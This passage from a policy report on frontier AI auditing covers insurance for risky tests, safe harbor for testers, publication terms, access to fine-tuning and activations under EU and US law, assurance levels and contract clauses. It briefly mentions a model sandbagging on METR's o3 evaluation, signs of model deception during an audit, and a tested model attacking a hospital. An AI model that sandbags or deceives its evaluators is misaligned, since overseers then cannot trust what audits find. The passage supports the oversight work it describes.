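Insurance suits some tests better than others. If the chemistry test, in which the model has no tools, had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $200 million of harm, the average loss would be $2,000. If a test with hacking tools had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the same harm, the average loss would be $200,000. An insurer would charge more than the average loss in either case. These odds are invented, and insurers would have to guess too, because they have few past accidents to base a price on. A policy would also cap the payout, so it could cover a break-in at a hospital but not the kind of catastrophe that Anthropic told investors might exceed the whole insurance industry's capacity.

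A written containment standard would make accidents less likely and help both sides show that they had taken reasonable care. Anthropic's new conditions for hacking tests could serve as a first draft. A court might still decide that the standard was too low, and companies that follow it may stop looking for flaws it doesn't list. A standard also can't rule out unknown software flaws like the one in the Hugging Face incident, so agents with hacking tools need stricter conditions than the chemistry model does.

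### Protecting testers who act in good faith

Testers also face legal risks, because trying to make a model misbehave may break the developer's terms of service, even if the purpose is to make the model safer. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and not to suspend their accounts. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for such protection.

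The proposal had little effect at first. Longpre and colleagues reviewed seven major developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025), a policy brief by members of the same team, repeated the finding. In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues still recommended that auditors and developers negotiate a safe harbor in each agreement, which suggests that it hasn't become routine.

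Software security is further ahead in protecting good-faith researchers from legal action. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends that organisations treat good-faith research under their disclosure policies as authorised and promise not to sue over it. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law.

A developer might worry that criminals would pose as testers to claim the protection. This is a serious problem if the developer promises protection to the general public, but much less so if it contracts with an auditor whose staff it has vetted.

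Defining what the protection covers is harder. Suppose the chemistry auditor notices signs of deception and starts asking the modified model about its own training. The developer might call this a breach, even if the auditor considers it a sensible follow-up. The contract can protect any question the auditor asks the model through the agreed interface, and exclude specific acts such as copying files or training another model on the answers.

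A developer's promise doesn't bind a prosecutor or a hospital that the model attacks. Only legislation could protect testers from either, and legislators would then have to decide who compensates the hospital.

### Agreeing on publication in advance

A developer and an auditor can agree on publication terms more easily before either knows the result. The contract could give the developer ten business days to point out factual errors and mark secrets, after which the auditor may publish. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct errors without letting them influence the conclusions. Charnock and colleagues would leave editorial control with the auditor and allow the developer only narrowly defined redactions. The auditor would tell readers whether any redaction matters to the conclusions, as METR did in its November assessment of Anthropic.

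Ten days may be too short to fix a dangerous flaw. The contract can let the developer withhold the technical details until it fixes the flaw or a final date passes, while the auditor publishes the conclusion on time. The two sides also need someone else to settle disputes about what counts as a secret, because a developer with the last word could remove embarrassing material by calling it confidential, and an auditor could publish something harmful by mistake. A security specialist whom both sides trust could rule within a few days.

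Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before the auditor publishes anything. Such a clause might persuade a nervous developer to accept its first deep audit, but it would make published audits misleading as a group. If four out of ten audits found serious problems, and developers withdrew from three of those four, only one of the seven published reports would describe serious problems, and readers would put the rate at 14% instead of 40%. An auditor that accepts an exit clause should therefore keep the right to announce that the audit began and that the developer ended it.

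Some findings are too sensitive to publish. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a redacted version. A board member who has read both can ask why the public version leaves something out.

Lawyers may object that a full report creates evidence for a future lawsuit. In 2020 a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A contract can't override such an order, but it can require the auditor to warn the developer, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive parts confidential. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will largely have to live with this risk, because an audit that could never reveal anything improper would provide no assurance.

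Payment also affects what auditors are willing to write. A fixed fee removes the reward for a favourable result, but an auditor may still hope for more work from the same company. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, and that the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum contribute first. No single company could then punish an auditor by ending its contract. But the companies would still control the money collectively unless an independent board chose the auditors and set their fees.

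### Sharing the cost

Developers could avoid repeating one another's work by adopting the same contract, vetting process and interface for deep access. If five developers each expected to spend $450,000 on setup, and half of that work was the same everywhere, sharing that half would cut their total cost from $2.25 million to $1.35 million. In a study for RUSI, Hurel and colleagues propose harmonised tiers of access and a shared governance framework, which could also let an auditor cleared at one company start sooner at the next.

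Sharing the machines themselves would be riskier, because developers would have to send their weights to a neutral facility where auditors could book time. That would bring back the risk that hosted access removes. A shared facility could more safely hold auditors' tools, secret test questions and an open model for practice.

The Frontier Model Forum wants assessments to be "fit-for-purpose", and its members could reasonably object that a two-day check and a month of fine-tuning need different contracts. Standard terms with tiers of access would meet that objection. A greater danger for auditors is that developers treat the standard terms as the most they ever have to offer, so the terms should include a way for auditors to request more access.

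### Equal access for internal and outside testers

Apollo Research worked with AVERI, the non-profit that helped test Gemini in an enclave, to develop its proposal that outside evaluators should normally get the same access as a developer's own. This rule would also limit arguments about cost, because a developer that has already built tools for reading activations would only have to pay to let an outsider use them.

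Charnock and colleagues want the same principle to apply to evaluators who work inside a company. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, have committed to hosting such evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI has signalled general support. How much the evaluators can do depends on which employees' access they are given. An alignment researcher may be able to fine-tune models and read their activations, while a risk analyst may be able to do neither. Charnock and colleagues name both as possible benchmarks, so an agreement should specify which applies.

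A developer can reply that it chose its employees and can dismiss them. But an auditor can accept the same vetting and also promise not to join a competitor for a year. US law similarly bars certain senior bank examiners for a year from taking paid work with banks they supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that an auditor under strict enough restrictions could be less likely to carry know-how to a rival than an employee who can join one at any time.

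Equal access has a more serious weakness. A developer that never fine-tunes its own models to look for dangerous skills would not have to let auditors do so, and the rule would therefore require the least access from the companies with the least knowledge of their own models. To address this, Apollo Research and AVERI add a minimum level of access that every evaluator should get, including fine-tuning and activations.

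### What the law requires

As of December 2026, none of the main US laws on frontier AI compels a developer to let an auditor fine-tune a model or read its activations. The European Commission can demand access to a model's internals, but private auditors can't use that power unless the Commission appoints them.

| Rule | Who gets access | Wording | Fine-tuning or activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, Appendix 3.4 | The developer's own evaluators | "Adequate access" | Activations, where appropriate |
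| EU code of practice, Appendix 3.5 | Outside evaluators | "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" | Depends on how one reads the code |
| EU regulation on Commission evaluations | The Commission and experts it appoints | "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model" | Activations, in effect; doesn't name fine-tuning |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly compliance auditors, from 2028 | "all materials reasonably necessary" | Names neither |
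| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | Developers must describe how they use third parties | No |
| Draft US SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Still a discussion draft | Depends on the final text |

According to Apollo Research, Appendix 3.4 of the EU code of practice says that adequate access for in-house evaluators includes the chain of thought and, as appropriate, activations, gradients and logits. Appendix 3.5 requires outside evaluations to follow Appendix 3.4, so an auditor can argue that outsiders should get the same access. A developer can answer that access appropriate for an employee isn't appropriate for an outsider. Apollo Research and AVERI want official guidelines to settle the question. The code is voluntary, and it excuses signatories from using outside evaluators in some cases, such as when a proper search finds nobody qualified.

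The AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the access the Commission may request, including model weights, source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Its phrase "inspect and modify the system state" most naturally covers reading and steering activations.

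The regulation doesn't mention fine-tuning, but the Commission could ask for the weights and do the training itself. It could also ask for "all levels of access granted to employees", which is close to the rule Apollo Research and AVERI propose. Each request must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a developer could contest one it considers excessive. The regulation's limits are still largely untested. It entered into force on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

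A developer that misjudges those limits and fails to provide access can face a large fine. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* puts the maximum at 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $68 billion, roughly four times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum would be about $2 billion.

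The Commission can order a developer to switch off logging that would record the evaluation. This conflicts with a safeguard for dangerous modified models, because without those logs the developer couldn't notice an intruder, just as it couldn't with an enclave. If the Commission uses this power with a modified chemistry model, it should keep its own log.

In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the Future of Life Institute supported access to weights and asked for two changes that bear on auditors. It wanted appointed experts to declare their interests, which the final regulation requires. It also wanted explicit access to versions with and without safeguards, but the final article on access doesn't mention them.

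From January 1, 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must check whether the developer complies with the law, including whether it follows its own safety framework, but doesn't have to test a model. If a company committed in its framework to fine-tune each model to look for dangerous skills, the auditor could ask for records of those runs, but the law doesn't clearly give the auditor a right to do its own.

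The developer may require the auditor to review material on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. It must publish the report within 30 days, with any redactions, and describe the type of information it removed and why. State officials who request the report also get a redacted copy. The report must describe the information the auditor reviewed, so readers should be able to tell if the auditor never had deep access.

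The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about eight times as many as the original training of the example model. It also removes one possible excuse for refusing early access. Giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so an early audit wouldn't oblige the developer to publish a transparency report.

**California and New York.** Neither state requires independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls Illinois's audit mandate its most significant departure from the California and New York laws. A developer in California that gives outsiders no more than prompt access can comply by describing that arrangement accurately.

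**Federal drafts.** Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. Evaluators working inside a company could still lack permission to train a model or read its activations, so supporters of deep access should ask for wording as specific as the EU's. Other drafts rely on private auditors. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, summarised by Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), would have a Commerce Department official license independent verification organisations. DLA Piper (2026) describes a similar licensing scheme in the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft.

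Industry's recorded objections are mostly about mandatory audits in general. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* described the Illinois audits as contentious among some industry groups. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required annual audits, mainly because the company wanted federal rather than state rules. The governor vetoed the bill. The Frontier Model Forum supports outside assessments "where appropriate", a phrase that leaves the choice to developers. None of these is an argument specifically against giving auditors a legal right to fine-tune models or access their activations, so legislators who propose such a right should expect objections that companies haven't yet made in public.

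### What an audit with limited access can conclude

While access remains mostly voluntary, auditors will often have to write their reports with less access than they asked for. METR did this in its preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3, warning that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning o3 could have deliberately done badly without METR noticing.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The examples in the last column apply their levels to the chemistry audit:

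| Level | What the audit involves | What the auditor might be able to say |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of a particular system that relies heavily on the company's information | The version we received showed no dangerous chemistry skill in our tests |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a wider look at the company | Internal records also support the company's account of how it tests and protects the model |
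| AAL-3 | Fewer untested assumptions, across all relevant systems and processes | We also checked the systems that produced those records |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks that can withstand deception by the company | The company could not have misled us about anything important |

"Frontier AI Auditing" describes AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the peak of current practice and a suitable baseline for frontier AI. It recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies and considers AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

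These levels measure something different from the access levels AL1 to AL3. An auditor could read every activation in a model and still reach only AAL-1, because it had to trust the developer about which model it was reading. An auditor with excellent company records but no fine-tuning access could describe the company's procedures in detail but could say little about what further training would bring out in the model. A report should therefore state both levels. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true, for example when the developer retrains the model.

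AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for auditors' work, covering access, independence and transparency. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published it in 2025. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) gives AEF-1's full title as "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". SecureBio follows principles that expand on AEF-1 in every model assessment it conducts, so developers that work with SecureBio already deal with a version of it.

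A minimum standard helps an auditor turn down a bad arrangement, or tell readers which condition the developer didn't meet. An audit that meets the standard can still reach a wrong finding about a model, though a company may present compliance as proof that the finding is correct. Evaluation organisations wrote AEF-1 and contributed to the AALs, so a regulator adopting either should also consult security specialists and developers.

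OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an assessment should disclose, including the system tested, the methods used to draw out its abilities and the resources available. Auditors should add the access they requested and didn't get. The auditor of the chemistry model might then report that ten days of prompting brought out no dangerous skill, but that the developer declined to allow fine-tuning, so the auditor can't rule out skills that training would reveal.

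### Clauses for an access agreement

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) recommends putting the terms, duration and renewal of access in writing, and making the arrangements last several years. The terms below suit the combined chemistry and test-awareness audit. The time limits are suggestions.

| Clause | Suggested terms |
|---|---|
| Scope | Name the model version, the training data, the layers to read and the results that may leave |
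| Time and renewal | Allow 20 business days, add a day for each day the system is down, and offer the same terms for later models |
| Further access | The developer answers new requests within two business days and explains any refusal in writing |
| Security | Auditors follow the same vetting and equipment rules as employees; the developer deletes the modified model and confirms it |
| Emergency stop | Either side can stop the test at once if the isolation fails |
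| Liability | Each side pays for failures of the precautions it controls; the auditor's share stops at its insurance limit |
| Safe harbor | The developer won't sue or ban auditors for good-faith testing within the scope |
| Corrections | The developer has ten business days to report factual errors; the auditor decides the final wording |
| Redactions | The developer may remove only listed types of secrets; the auditor may say what kind of material is missing and whether it matters; a neutral specialist settles disputes |
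| Withdrawal | The auditor may announce that the audit began, what access it had and who ended it |
| Full report | The board receives the full report, and so does a regulator where the law provides for it |
| Payment | The fee, if any, doesn't depend on the findings or on whether the auditor publishes them |
| Conflicts of interest | Auditors disclose financial and personal ties and wait a year before joining the developer or a competitor |
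| Legal demands | The auditor warns the developer of court orders where it lawfully can; nothing in the agreement limits whistleblowing |

If the developer accepts only some of these terms, the auditor should be more willing to give up a test than the right to report that the developer refused it. A regulator who reads that the developer refused fine-tuning access can ask why. If the auditor gets deep access but can't publish without permission, the regulator may never learn that there is anything to ask about.
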